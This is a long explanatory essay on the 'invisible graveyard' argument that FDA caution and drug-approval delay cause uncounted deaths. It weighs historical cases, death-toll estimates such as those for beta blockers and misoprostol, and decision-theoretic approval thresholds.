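# The invisible graveyard: deaths from regulatory delay and excessive caution

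## What is the invisible graveyard, and why would a regulator be too cautious?

The invisible graveyard refers to the people who died because a regulator delayed, rejected or discouraged a product that would have saved them. The term comes from arguments over the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Economists and free-market writers use the phrase to argue that the agency holds drugs back too long, and that the resulting deaths go uncounted because each one looks like an ordinary death from disease. Critics of regulation have since applied the same reasoning to other technologies, including artificial intelligence.

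The FDA requires premarket approval, which means a company may not sell a new drug until the agency has judged it acceptable. The company tests the drug in patients, often for years, then sends the results to the agency's reviewers. Premarket approval is one application of the precautionary principle, the view that governments should restrict a possibly dangerous activity until someone shows it to be safe.

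A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, the economists Daniel Klein and Alex Tabarrok set them out in a table, roughly as follows.

| | The drug is beneficial | The drug is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **The FDA allows it** | Correct decision | Type I error. People can identify the victims and trace the harm to the drug. |
| **The FDA does not allow it** | Type II error. Nobody can identify the victims. | Correct decision |

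The terms Type I and Type II error come from statistics. A Type I error is approving a product that is harmful or does not work, and a Type II error is rejecting or delaying one that is safe and works, though some writers swap the two. Delay alone can cause deaths, even if the product is eventually approved. Critics use the term drug lag when a medicine reaches patients later in one country than in another, and drug loss when testing and approval cost so much that nobody develops the medicine. The victims of drug loss are the hardest to trace because the drug that could have helped them was never developed.

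Klein and Tabarrok conclude from the table that both columns should be added up. A reform that led to hundreds of extra deaths from bad drugs would still be worth having if it saved thousands of people who now die waiting. Few people would dispute the arithmetic, but there is disagreement over whether the FDA's caution causes more deaths than it prevents. The critics' first piece of evidence that it does is a theory about blame.

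### Where the idea comes from

The argument descends from *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*, a pamphlet that the French economist Frédéric Bastiat published in July 1850. In its first chapter, a boy breaks a window and his father pays a glazier six francs to replace it. Onlookers console the father by saying that glaziers need work too. Bastiat grants that the glazier gains, but points out that the father might otherwise have spent the six francs on shoes. The shoemaker, whom Econlib's English text describes as "always in the shadow", never learns that he lost a sale.

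Bastiat was criticizing public spending and trade barriers, and the drug argument has the same structure. But Bastiat knew the size of the unseen loss, because it was the same six francs the shopkeeper paid to replace the window. Anyone who makes the drug argument has to estimate how many patients a withheld drug would have saved, and that estimate can be badly off.

American drug law grew out of deaths that everyone could see. A medicine sold in 1937 contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and killed 105 Americans, according to Truth on the Market's *A Brief History of the US Drug Approval Process* (2023). The outcry led to a 1938 law that required companies to test drugs for safety before selling them. The FDA then had sixty days to object to a new drug, and if it didn't, the company could sell it.

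The next disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in Germany in 1957 and eventually in more than forty countries. It caused severe birth defects, typically stunted limbs, in thousands of babies. In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey received the application in 1960 and held it up while she looked into reports of nerve damage. Before she had finished, doctors abroad discovered the birth defects. Some 20,000 Americans had already taken the drug on a nominally experimental basis, 624 of them reported as pregnant (Edgar and Rothman, *New Rules for New Drugs*, 1990). But it never went on general sale in the United States, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal.

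Senator Estes Kefauver had long struggled to rein in drug companies over their prices. The thalidomide disaster won him the support he needed, and both houses of Congress passed the 1962 amendments unanimously. The FDA now had to approve a drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a company could sell a drug unless the FDA objected. Companies also had to show that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, a rule known as the efficacy requirement. Critics often point out that thalidomide worked well as a sedative. Its problem was safety, which the 1938 law already covered.

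Edgar and Rothman thought Kelsey's success taught the staff to be careful, since "there were no prizes for government employees who said yes". A later essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants the efficacy requirement removed, cites two drug researchers who believed that even the tests required after 1962 would have missed the birth defects, because few laboratories used the strain of rodent that would have revealed them. If they were right, waiting protected Americans because the harm appeared first in patients in other countries. That makes the case an awkward precedent, since waiting will eventually expose almost any dangerous drug but delays the good ones just as long.

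Sam Kazman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), another free-market group, made this complaint in his 1990 article *Deadly Overcaution*. He wrote that the FDA habitually announces that a newly approved drug will save lives. If it will start saving them tomorrow, he asked, "how many people died yesterday waiting for the agency to act?" By "yesterday" he meant the two to three years that a review then took. He accepted that much of the testing before the review would happen even without the FDA.

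The question is a good one but slightly loaded, because we ask it only about drugs that passed. When an application arrived, nobody could be sure whether the drug was safe and effective. The review also stops some drugs that would have hurt people or done nothing for them, and a fair count has to include those too.

Kazman had already called the victims invisible, as did the economist Walter Williams in an October 2010 column titled "Invisible Victims", which Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021) reprints in part. The image of a graveyard appears in August 2015 in Tabarrok's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE). Tabarrok wrote that patients who die because the agency held back a useful medicine are "buried in an invisible graveyard". He did not present the phrase as new and may not have been the first to use it. By December 2018, Williams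 was treating it as an established term in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims* (2018).

COVID-19 brought the argument a much larger audience. In 2021 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander blamed the FDA for needless delays to tests and vaccines, and insisted that such delays were not unique to the pandemic. His main example was a condition, with only a few hundred American cases, in which babies cannot absorb food and must be fed fluid through a vein. Researchers in the 1990s concluded that the approved fluid needed fish oil. According to Alexander, the FDA did not approve a version with fish oil until 2018, and babies died in the meantime.

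Econlib quoted the post at length, and some readers objected. One, who had looked further into the fish-oil case, said he would bet that a proper trial would find no benefit. Another pointed out that Alexander had partly withdrawn his suggestion that the FDA was worse than its foreign counterparts. Even a vivid example of a Type II error holds only if the drug works, which is what a review is meant to determine.

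### How blame reaches the official

The theory is about what happens to a decent official after each kind of mistake. Like most people who make this argument, Alexander did not think FDA staff were stupid or callous.

When the FDA approves a harmful drug, a patient takes it and falls ill, and a doctor connects the two. Reporters interview the family. People blame the manufacturer and the officials who approved the drug. FDA reviewers have legal immunity, so the penalty they face is public: a congressional hearing, hostile coverage, a damaged career.

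Suppose the agency delays approving a good drug. A patient dies of the disease, and the doctor truthfully says that nothing more could be done. The family has never heard of the drug application, so it has no reason to be angry with the agency. The reviewer loses nothing by asking the company for one more study, and the study may prevent a disaster.

A little algebra shows what this implies. Say a reviewer puts the chance that a drug is harmful at $p$. Let $B_1$ be the blame for approving a harmful drug and $B_2$ the blame for holding back a good one. Approving carries an expected blame of $pB_1$ and refusing carries $(1-p)B_2$, so a reviewer who cared about nothing else would approve only when

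$$p < \frac{B_2}{B_1 + B_2}.$$

The same calculation works for patients if the actual harms, $H_1$ and $H_2$, replace the blame. If the two harms are equal, patients gain on average from the approval of any drug that is more likely to be good than bad. But a reviewer who expects ten times as much blame for a bad approval as for the opposite mistake would wait until the chance of harm fell below one in eleven. These numbers are invented, but in general the reviewer is too cautious whenever the ratio of blame, $B_1/B_2$, is larger than the ratio of harm, $H_1/H_2$.

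Critics like to cite Alexander Schmidt, a cardiologist who ran the FDA in the 1970s, as evidence that regulators are blamed far more for approving drugs than for failing to approve them. In a statement that Kazman reproduces, Schmidt said he was "unable to find a single instance" of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, but hearings to criticize approvals had been "so frequent that we aren't able to count them". He thought the message to staff could not be clearer.

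Henninger, in *Drug Lag*, dates the remark to 1972, while Williams dates it to 1974. Schmidt could not have made it as commissioner in 1972, since President Nixon appointed him in 1973, according to the Ford Library. The 1974 date fits, because Schmidt had his own difficult encounter with the Senate that year.

The record of that encounter is less one-sided than the quotation. The U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1974) shows that Senator Edward Kennedy opened the hearings in August 1974 by setting out two complaints about the agency. Some critics said that its "go slow policies" kept Americans from treatments available abroad, while others said it was lax and let unsafe drugs through. Delay was therefore on Congress's agenda, at least formally. However, the first day's witnesses were mostly the FDA's own employees, under subpoena, and the president of the drug manufacturers'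 association did not testify until the second day.

Schmidt still resented the hearing in 1985, when he recorded an oral history for the FDA. He called it an ambush and complained that he and his senior staff spent weeks answering charges when they could have been approving drugs. Hearings can also slow a regulator in this second way, by taking up staff time, even if nobody is afraid. Schmidt was not a neutral witness, though, since a commissioner has good reason to blame Congress for his agency's slowness.

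Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994 and later became a fierce critic of it, described the pressure lower in the agency. In the early 1980s he led the team reviewing human insulin made by genetic engineering. According to his account, quoted by Klein and Tabarrok, the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

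Miller contrasted this with the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which the agency approved and which turned out to cause temporary paralysis in a small number of people. The press and Congress harshly criticized everyone involved. The insulin story is Miller's recollection of one conversation, and he tells it to make a point. But the supervisor he describes had no doubts about the drug and worried only about how a mistake would look, which closely matches what the theory predicts.

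### Can anyone see the victims?

In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters outside Washington. They lay on the ground with hand-painted tombstones, one of which read "I died for the Sins of the FDA". These patients, at least, could see the graveyard nearly three decades before Tabarrok's article.

They also got results. Rules issued in May 1987, as the pressure was building, already let companies sell some experimental drugs for "serious" or immediately life-threatening diseases. Edgar and Rothman doubted that any official would want to tell a hostile hearing why some group's illness did not count as serious. In this case, the threat of a hearing pushed officials towards allowing sales. The review of AZT, the first AIDS drug, took 107 days by Kazman's count, while the average at the end of the decade was over 32 months.

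This episode counts against the claim that nobody sees the victims of delay, but it tends to support the theory behind the claim, because the agency moved faster once the victims were visible. It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because AIDS was fatal and had no other treatment, so a regulator who thought only about patients would have hurried too.

Patient pressure on the FDA did not end with AIDS. Another Cato Institute essay concludes that consumers have far more influence over FDA policy than they had half a century ago. *The FDA keeps breaking its word to dying patients* (Cover, 2026), an opinion piece published in the Washington Examiner in July 2026, accuses the agency of reversals that stall treatments for rare diseases. Headlines like this make some of the patients waiting for treatment visible to the public.

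Defenders of the argument reply that such patients are exceptions. People with AIDS were well organized and knew which drugs were in development. Most sick people and their families do not follow drug applications or foreign medical news. Kazman thought AIDS treatments would have been far scarcer if the patients had been as scattered as those with most other critical diseases.

The manufacturers do know, but each will need the agency's goodwill for its next product. Kazman gives the example of misoprostol, an ulcer drug already on sale in 43 other countries when the FDA approved it in 1988. He says the maker was pleased with the speed of the review and did not want to antagonize an agency on which its business depended.

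The point about patients seems right to me­dical outsiders and insiders alike; the one about companies needs trimming.

A firm may keep quiet while its trade association complains for all its members, as the manufacturers' association did before Kennedy's subcommittees in 1974. Edgar and Rothman describe "withering attacks" on the agency over drug lag from both industry and academics. In May 1980 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, published a report whose title called drug approval a lengthy process that delays important new drugs. Delay has had plenty of publicity as a general grievance, but critics usually can't name a person who would be alive without it.

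The other half of the table also needs correcting, because bad approvals have an invisible graveyard too. Klein and Tabarrok assume that the victims of a bad drug are easy to find, which is true of thalidomide because the injury was so distinctive, but not of a drug that slightly raises the risk of something common. ProPublica's *FDA Repays Industry by Rushing Risky Drugs to Market* describes Uloric, a gout medicine whose manufacturer reported that patients taking it were 34 percent more likely to die of heart disease than patients on an alternative. Many gout patients have heart attacks anyway, so no doctor can tell which of them the drug killed. Someone who dies while taking a useless drug instead of a good one is just as hard to identify.

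On this version of the theory, a reviewer who fears blame would be strictest about strange and sudden injuries, and more relaxed about drugs that do not work or whose harm shows up only in statistics. The reviewer would act fastest for patients who are organized and slowest for those who are few and scattered. Kazman also predicts stricter review of new drugs where an adequate treatment already exists, because nobody will miss the improvement.

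Some of the history fits the idea that reviewers are cautious because they fear political blame. Kazman reports that the average review lengthened from seven months to thirty between 1962 and 1967, just after Kelsey got her medal. But the law had also changed to require reviewers to judge efficacy and explicitly approve each drug, which takes longer whether or not they fear blame. Edgar and Rothman offer another explanation for the caution: the FDA paid less than private employers and so tended to attract people with a sense of mission about protecting consumers. Such people would be careful even without pressure from Congress.

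The FDA also faces criticism from the other side, with ProPublica complaining that it approves risky drugs too quickly. In a 2017 *Milbank Quarterly* article, former FDA deputy commissioner Joshua Sharfstein defended the agency's reviews as both thorough and fast. Schmidt saw a little wisdom in an old agency saying that if both sides criticize you about equally, you are probably about where you ought to be. There cannot be much wisdom in it if the critics of delay are right, because the people with the strongest complaint about delay are dead or unaware of it, which makes the volume of protest a poor guide to the balance of harm.

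The blame theory plausibly explains why a regulator would lean towards refusal. It can't tell us how far the FDA leans, because nobody has measured the blame on either side, and pressure from patients and companies may offset some of it. A strong motive for delay could produce a lag of a few weeks or many years, and the number of deaths depends on the length of the lag and how well the delayed drugs worked.

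## How many people have died waiting for drugs?

Most estimates of the invisible graveyard come from one multiplication. If a drug saves $L$ lives a year and the regulator holds it up for $D$ years, the delay leads to $L \times D$ deaths. A one-year delay to a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year would lead to 1,000 deaths.

That answer is right only if everyone who could benefit takes the drug from the first day, the drug works as well as the early studies suggested, and nobody learned anything useful during the delay. Drugs come into use slowly, and the benefits seen in early studies often shrink in larger trials. Part of any delay is spent on testing that most patients would want.

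Slow uptake matters less than it seems to, for a reason that Kazman gave in his CEI article. A drug that needs five years to catch on will need them whenever the FDA approves it, so a delay pushes the whole process back. Once use has levelled off at a share $u$ of the patients who could benefit, the total loss comes to

$$\text{deaths from delay} \approx u \times L \times D.$$

To estimate how many people died because a drug was delayed, we need to know how many patients eventually take it, but we don't have to assume full use on the first day. Critics usually assume that every patient eventually takes the drug.

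### Gieringer's total

In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford University, tried to estimate the toll for all drugs at once. He looked at how far death rates from eleven diseases fell between 1950 and 1977 and subtracted the declines already under way before the new drugs arrived. He then asked doctors and pharmacologists how much of the remaining decline was due to the drugs. Their answers added up to what he called a "best guess" of 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people by 1977.

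On the low figure, new drugs cut the death rate by 50/27, or about 1.85 per 100,000, in each of the 27 years. If every drug had come a year late, that improvement would always have been a year behind. The result for a population of about 200 million is

$$\frac{50}{27} \times \frac{200{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} \times 10 \approx 37{,}000 \text{ deaths per decade.}$$

The high figure gives 76,000. Leaving out tuberculosis, whose most important drugs predate 1950, lowers the range to between 32,000 and 65,000. Reports at the time put the average review of an important new drug at 8 to 19 months, so Gieringer scaled the numbers to those review times and arrived at 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade.

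To estimate the benefit of strict review, he listed the drug disasters since 1950 that had killed or disabled at least 100 people. Most had happened in countries with looser rules. He estimated that at foreign rates, the United States would have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 disabling injuries over thirty years. That is 3,000 casualties a decade, which he generously rounded up to 5,000, or 10,000 at worst. On these figures, delay did more harm than strict review prevented, probably by a wide margin.

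Gieringer acknowledged weaknesses in his estimate. High blood pressure and stroke account for about three-quarters of his total, and he admitted that the drugs for high blood pressure "languished for many years" after approval. In the early 1960s only 12 percent of Americans with the condition had it under control, and a public education campaign in the 1970s helped raise that share substantially. Approving the drugs a year sooner might have saved few people if doctors were not prescribing them. He added that the FDA may share the blame, since for years it approved the drugs only for severe cases.

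He also conceded that most of the gains came from drugs approved before 1962, when reviews were short. His total is therefore a projection of how many deaths delay would cause if later drugs were equally good, not a count of people who died. Later writers have been less careful. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a companion page to Klein and Tabarrok's, says Gieringer put the deaths from delay in the hundreds of thousands, but his own summary was "tens of thousands of lives per decade".

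An apparent flaw in Gieringer's estimate makes little difference to the result. He blamed the FDA for its full review time but credited it only for being stricter than foreign regulators, whose reviews also took time. The General Accounting Office had found that approval was 6 to 18 months quicker in four out of five foreign countries. Using that gap instead of the full review time gives 16,000 to 114,000 deaths per decade, nearly the same range.

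The safety side of the comparison is the bigger problem. Gieringer's comparison favors the FDA in some ways, because it sets deaths from delay against both deaths and injuries from bad drugs, and leaves out non-fatal strokes and drugs that nobody developed. But he counted only disasters that somebody had noticed and reported, which leaves out the hidden victims of bad approvals. His estimate makes it plausible that the long reviews of the 1970s caused thousands of deaths a year, but it can't show that they caused more deaths than they prevented.

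### Beta blockers

Critics usually cite single drugs rather than totals, and their favorite example is the beta blockers, a class of heart medicines. In November 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, to prevent second heart attacks, and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 Americans a year. The trial behind the decision had been published seven months earlier, so Gieringer estimated that 4,000 to 5,800 people died because of the review.

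He then estimated a much larger toll of 45,000 to 70,000 deaths by applying the same rate to seven years of delay. William Wardell, a leading researcher on drug lag, had pointed to clinical evidence from as early as 1974 that beta blockers prevented second heart attacks. The larger estimate is several times the toll of thalidomide and the other major drug disasters.

The death toll is twelve times as high if the count starts in 1974 instead of 1981, and the right starting date depends on how convincing the earlier evidence was. The 1981 trial gave some heart patients a placebo instead of timolol, which its doctors could hardly have justified if they had thought the question was settled in 1974. That makes the smaller number much easier to defend.

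Even that estimate should be lowered, because American doctors already had a beta blocker. The FDA had approved propranolol in 1968 for other conditions, and doctors could legally prescribe it off-label to heart attack patients. Gieringer acknowledged this in a footnote but replied that doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe a drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved. That is a fair point, and it makes the agency partly responsible. But some of these patients died because their doctors did not think of propranolol or did not trust the evidence, and a faster review of timolol would have led only some of those doctors to prescribe a beta blocker.

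Kazman quotes Wardell's 1978 claim that practolol, another beta blocker, "could now be saving 10,000 lives each year" in the United States, with side effects that were trivial by comparison. But Gieringer's table of drug disasters also includes practolol, with about 1,000 injury claims in Britain between 1969 and 1975, a hundred of them severe.

Both entries can be right. Ten thousand lives a year would outweigh several thousand injuries, and by 1978 Wardell knew about the harm and thought doctors could limit it. However, the side effects emerged only after 250,000 patient-years of use in Britain, far more than any trial would provide. If American patients had started taking practolol in the early 1970s, they would have been among the patients whose injuries revealed the problem. The manufacturer also never applied to sell the drug in the United States, so the FDA may have discouraged it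 but did not delay a review of it.

Donald Kennedy, then the FDA commissioner, defended the delay on the grounds that some beta blockers were suspected of causing tumors, and the agency wanted long-term animal studies before large numbers of people took them for years. Wardell thought this was absurd given how many heart patients were dying. Wardell may well have been right, but Kennedy was describing a deliberate precaution against a specific danger, not an application waiting for someone to review it.

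### Misoprostol

Kazman made his own estimate for misoprostol, which protects the stomach against ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers. The FDA estimated that these ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year. The manufacturer reported a fifteenfold reduction in ulcers, so Kazman treated the drug as 94 percent effective. He applied that rate to the deaths expected during the review, which lasted nine and a half months, and attributed 8,000 to 15,000 deaths to the delay.

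The 94 percent figure is the weakest part of the estimate because it refers to ulcers, not deaths. Most ulcers never bleed dangerously, and a drug can prevent many of the minor ones without preventing the same share of the fatal ones. In MUCOSA, a 1995 trial of nearly 9,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, patients on misoprostol had about 40 percent fewer serious complications such as bleeding. They were also more likely to drop out early, mainly because of diarrhea, which suggests that many people would not have stayed on the drug. The table below repeats Kazman's calculation with these changes.

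| Effect on deaths | Share of patients taking it | Deaths during the review |
|---|---|---|
| 94% fewer (Kazman) | All | 7,400 to 14,900 |
| 40% fewer | All | 3,200 to 6,300 |
| 40% fewer | One in ten | 320 to 630 |

The one-in-ten share is only an illustration, but with a realistic effect and modest uptake, the estimated toll drops from many thousands to hundreds. Hundreds of deaths in less than a year would still be serious. Kazman called his figure a starting point and invited the FDA to produce a better one.

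His example of streptokinase, which dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks, is better supported because researchers had counted deaths. The drug cut deaths in hospital by 18 percent. About 700,000 Americans a year reached hospital with a heart attack and 9 percent of them died there, so the drug could have saved about 11,000 lives a year, or 22,000 over the two years of review. This estimate still assumes that every patient would have received it.

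The case of TPA, a rival clot-dissolver, shows why reviewers ask for deaths to be counted. Researchers stopped an early comparison with the older drug, streptokinase, because TPA seemed so much better at clearing arteries. But the FDA's advisers wanted proof that patients lived longer, which infuriated critics. Kazman mentions in his endnotes a March 1990 study that cast doubt on whether TPA was any better than streptokinase.

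### What happened when reviews got faster

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for quicker decisions. The agency promised to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, with a six-month target for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The fees paid for much of the reviewing, so patients could get drugs sooner without the agency accepting weaker evidence.

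Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005) that quicker access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. That is equivalent to preventing 18,000 to 31,000 deaths, if each death takes away ten years of life. They compared this with the harm from drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons, for which their extreme upper bound was about 56,000 life-years. The journal version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), proposed the method as a general way to judge the agency's choices between speed and safety.

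This is much better than multiplying by an assumed delay, because it covers an actual policy change and both kinds of error. Philipson and colleagues got the life-years by estimating the economic value of getting drugs earlier and converting it into health, not by counting patients. They counted harm only from withdrawn drugs, which leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings and drugs that never worked. Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Faster review comes out ahead across these ranges, but only narrowly when the lowest gain is compared with the highest cost.

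Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, looked for harm that such a calculation might miss. He compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with all the others approved between 1993 and 2005. After the FDA found mistakes in his data, he published corrected numbers, which KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline, 15 percent were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box", the strongest warning a label can carry, compared with 5 percent of the other 226.

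The percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings and accused the FDA of missing many more, so data quality matters a great deal. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, redid the analysis from a follow-up paper by Carpenter's group, using cleaner data and allowing for other differences between the drugs. It found the relationship "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had an interest in that answer, but it is not surprising with so few drugs.

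Even if Carpenter was right, the problem was rushing at the last minute, not short reviews as such. In a passage reproduced by Psychiatric Times, he and his colleagues argued that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk.

The faster reviews also changed which country's patients waited. Of the 204 new drugs introduced in the United States between 1977 and 1987, 114 were already available in Britain, on average more than five years earlier. Few drugs reached the United States first. By the late 1990s researchers thought the drug lag might be disappearing, and it then reversed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues compared regulators in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012 and found that about 64 percent of the new drugs approved on both sides of the Atlantic in the previous decade had reached the United States first. The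 famous death counts cover a period when the FDA was much slower than its foreign counterparts, so it would be a mistake to apply them to the FDA of the 2020s.

### Caution, testing and empty desks

The wait for a new drug can have several causes, and only some of them are excessive caution. Between 1996 and 1998, the average new drug spent 5.9 years in human testing and 1.4 years under review. Eliminating the review would have shortened that time by less than a fifth, and much of the testing would happen even without the FDA.

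It is hard to say how much safety the extra time adds. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* cites a comparison from the years of the drug lag in which about 3 percent of approved drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons in the United States and Spain, and about 4 percent in Britain. If longer American reviews had been catching many dangerous drugs, we would expect a larger difference between the United States and the other two countries. But the comparison does not cover drugs that are safe but useless.

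Regulators can also approve a drug early and finish the testing afterwards. The FDA does this through accelerated approval, which gives a rough idea of how often early approval proves justified. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 new cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later gave 33 of them full approval, 11 left the market and 8 were still unresolved. Patients got the 33 drugs months or years sooner, but others took drugs that were later withdrawn, though only two withdrawals were over safety.

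Letting companies postpone studies until after approval works only if they finish them. Hilzenrath (2026) found in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many studies the FDA had let companies postpone were behind schedule or overdue. A regulator who expects such delays has a legitimate reason to require the evidence before approval.

Some delay occurs because the FDA is short of staff, not because it needs more evidence. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*, reported that the agency's drug center had a net loss of 1,093 staff in fiscal 2025, after a gain of 259 the year before. The center for vaccines and other biological products lost another 224. In BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025), company leaders said that the agency was answering more slowly and giving worse guidance to companies planning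 trials, and that small firms were hit hardest. Most would speak only anonymously because they feared harming their relationship with the FDA.

The FDA has been trying to rebuild, but it was still badly understaffed in November 2026 (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). That month it also appeared to have paused a pilot program for very fast reviews (Liu 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). On December 1 it was back under an acting commissioner, and some analysts doubted that it would have a permanent one during President Trump's second term (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The agency also had hundreds of vacancies in 2016, when KFF Health News published *FDA’s Drug Approval Team Copes With 700 Unfilled Jobs*.

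The invisible graveyard includes people who die because nobody has yet read a drug's application, but their deaths are not a reason to accept weaker evidence. Hiring more reviewers would help prevent such deaths, while lowering the standard of proof might not, because someone would still have to read the application.

### Drugs that nobody developed

None of these sums includes drug loss, which the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure in 1973. He built a statistical model of how many new drugs companies introduced each year before the 1962 amendments, based mainly on the size of the market two years earlier. The model predicted 41 a year afterwards, but the actual average was 16. Peltzman blamed regulation for the whole difference and estimated that it cost consumers $350 million to $450 million a year, against benefits of about $100 million. Gieringer, who was sympathetic, pointed out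 that the decline began some months before the amendments took effect and that other countries had similar declines. Companies may also have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. Regulation probably explains part of the difference, and later studies agree that it had some effect.

In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams published a more recent estimate, for cancer. They noted that no company had ever won approval for a drug to prevent lung cancer, while eight drugs for its most advanced form had been approved in five years. A prevention trial that waits for deaths can use up most of a 20-year patent. For blood cancers, the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for survival, and companies invest more in those cancers. The economists calculated that Americans diagnosed with other cancers in 2003 lost about 890,000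 life-years because trials for those cancers take longer, with a margin of error from roughly 70,000 to 1.7 million. David Henderson, writing on EconLog in 2016, blamed the FDA for insisting on survival. One reader objected that the estimate assumes reliable surrogates, which somebody has to pay to find, and that the FDA had approved two diabetes drugs on blood sugar alone that turned out to harm patients. Another cited an investigation showing that 74 percent of the cancer drugs approved in the previous decade had already relied on surrogates. The economists also suggested public funding and changes to patents. The FDA is responsible for the loss only where it refuses to accept a reliable surrogate, and the 890,000 figure does not separate those cases from the ones where nobody has found a surrogate.

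## How cautious should a drug regulator be?

A regulator cannot determine how strict to be with the next application by counting past deaths. Nobody knows in advance whether a drug works, and any standard of evidence will let through some useless drugs and keep out some good ones. Regulators can use decision theory to choose the standard that does the least harm on average.

Suppose a company gives its drug to half the patients in a trial and a placebo to the rest. The trial score $z$ is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. If the drug is useless, $z$ will be somewhere around 0. If it works, $z$ will be around a positive number $d$, which is larger when the drug has a bigger effect or the trial has more patients. The regulator approves the drug if $z$ exceeds a cut-off. Statisticians usually describe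 the cut-off by its significance threshold, which is the highest chance of passing that the trial's design gives a useless drug. The usual threshold of 2.5 percent corresponds to a cut-off of 1.96.

Before the trial, let $p_0$ be the chance that the drug is useless and $p_1$ the chance that it works. Let $L_1$ be the loss from approving a useless drug (a Type I error) and $L_2$ the loss from rejecting a working one (a Type II error). If scores follow a bell curve, a working drug is $e^{dz-d^2/2}$ times as likely as a useless one to produce a score of $z$. Approval has the lower expected loss when $p_1L_2e^{dz-d^2/2}$ is greater than $p_0L_1$, and taking logarithms gives

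$$z > \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{p_0L_1}{p_1L_2}.$$

A trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a working drug at the usual threshold has $d = 3.24$. For a trial of that size, the formula gives these results.

| Assumptions | Best threshold (useless drugs that pass) | Working drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Half of candidates work, equal losses | 5.3% | 95% |
| Half work, missing a good drug is five times worse | 13% | 98% |
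| One in ten works, equal losses | 1.1% | 83% |
| One in ten works, missing a good drug is five times worse | 3.6% | 92% |

Critics of the FDA tend to stress how much harm a missed drug does ($L_2$), and its defenders point out how many promising drugs fail. The two sides can agree on the algebra and still want thresholds that differ by more than a factor of ten. The conventional threshold of 2.5 percent is best when $p_0L_1$ is about three times $p_1L_2$. That would be true if half of all candidates worked and a bad approval did three times as much harm as a missed drug, or if the harms were equal and one candidate in four worked. The formula leaves out the blame that falls on the reviewer.

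The threshold is the share of useless drugs that pass the trial, which is easy to confuse with the share of approved drugs that are useless. If one candidate in ten works, then out of every hundred candidates the usual trial will pass nine of the ten working drugs and about two of the ninety useless ones, so about a fifth of the approved drugs will be useless. At a threshold of 13 percent, more than half of the approved drugs would be useless.

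### Filling in the numbers

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, estimated the best thresholds for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. Their estimate for pancreatic cancer was 23.9 to 27.8 percent, roughly ten times the usual threshold. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, which would make the usual threshold too lenient.

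Montazerhodjat and Lo set out the method in their 2015 working paper of the same title. They assumed that half of all candidate drugs work. To estimate the losses, they scored each disease from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using a national study of the burden of disease in 2010. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the side effects of medical treatment 0.07. They also let the size of the trial vary, because a larger trial gives a clearer answer but keeps patients waiting longer. Twenty of the 25 diseases were above 2.5 percent, including cirrhosis of the liver at 16.6 percent.

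The strict threshold for prostate drugs is due partly to the size of the trial recommended under the model, which has about 2,400 patients in each group, compared with roughly 1,350 in a conventional trial. A larger trial can use a stricter threshold and still detect almost every drug that works. With the same losses and a conventional trial, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.2 percent, which is looser than the FDA's standard. So the model does not show that the FDA is too lenient with prostate drugs at the trial sizes companies normally use.

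The pancreatic result depends on the generous assumption that a missed drug would have cured the disease, so the model counts the disease's whole burden as the harm from missing the drug. If a working drug removed only a tenth of that burden, the best threshold for the same trial would fall from 28 percent to about 8 percent. If, in addition, only one candidate drug in ten worked, the best threshold would be 1.4 percent.

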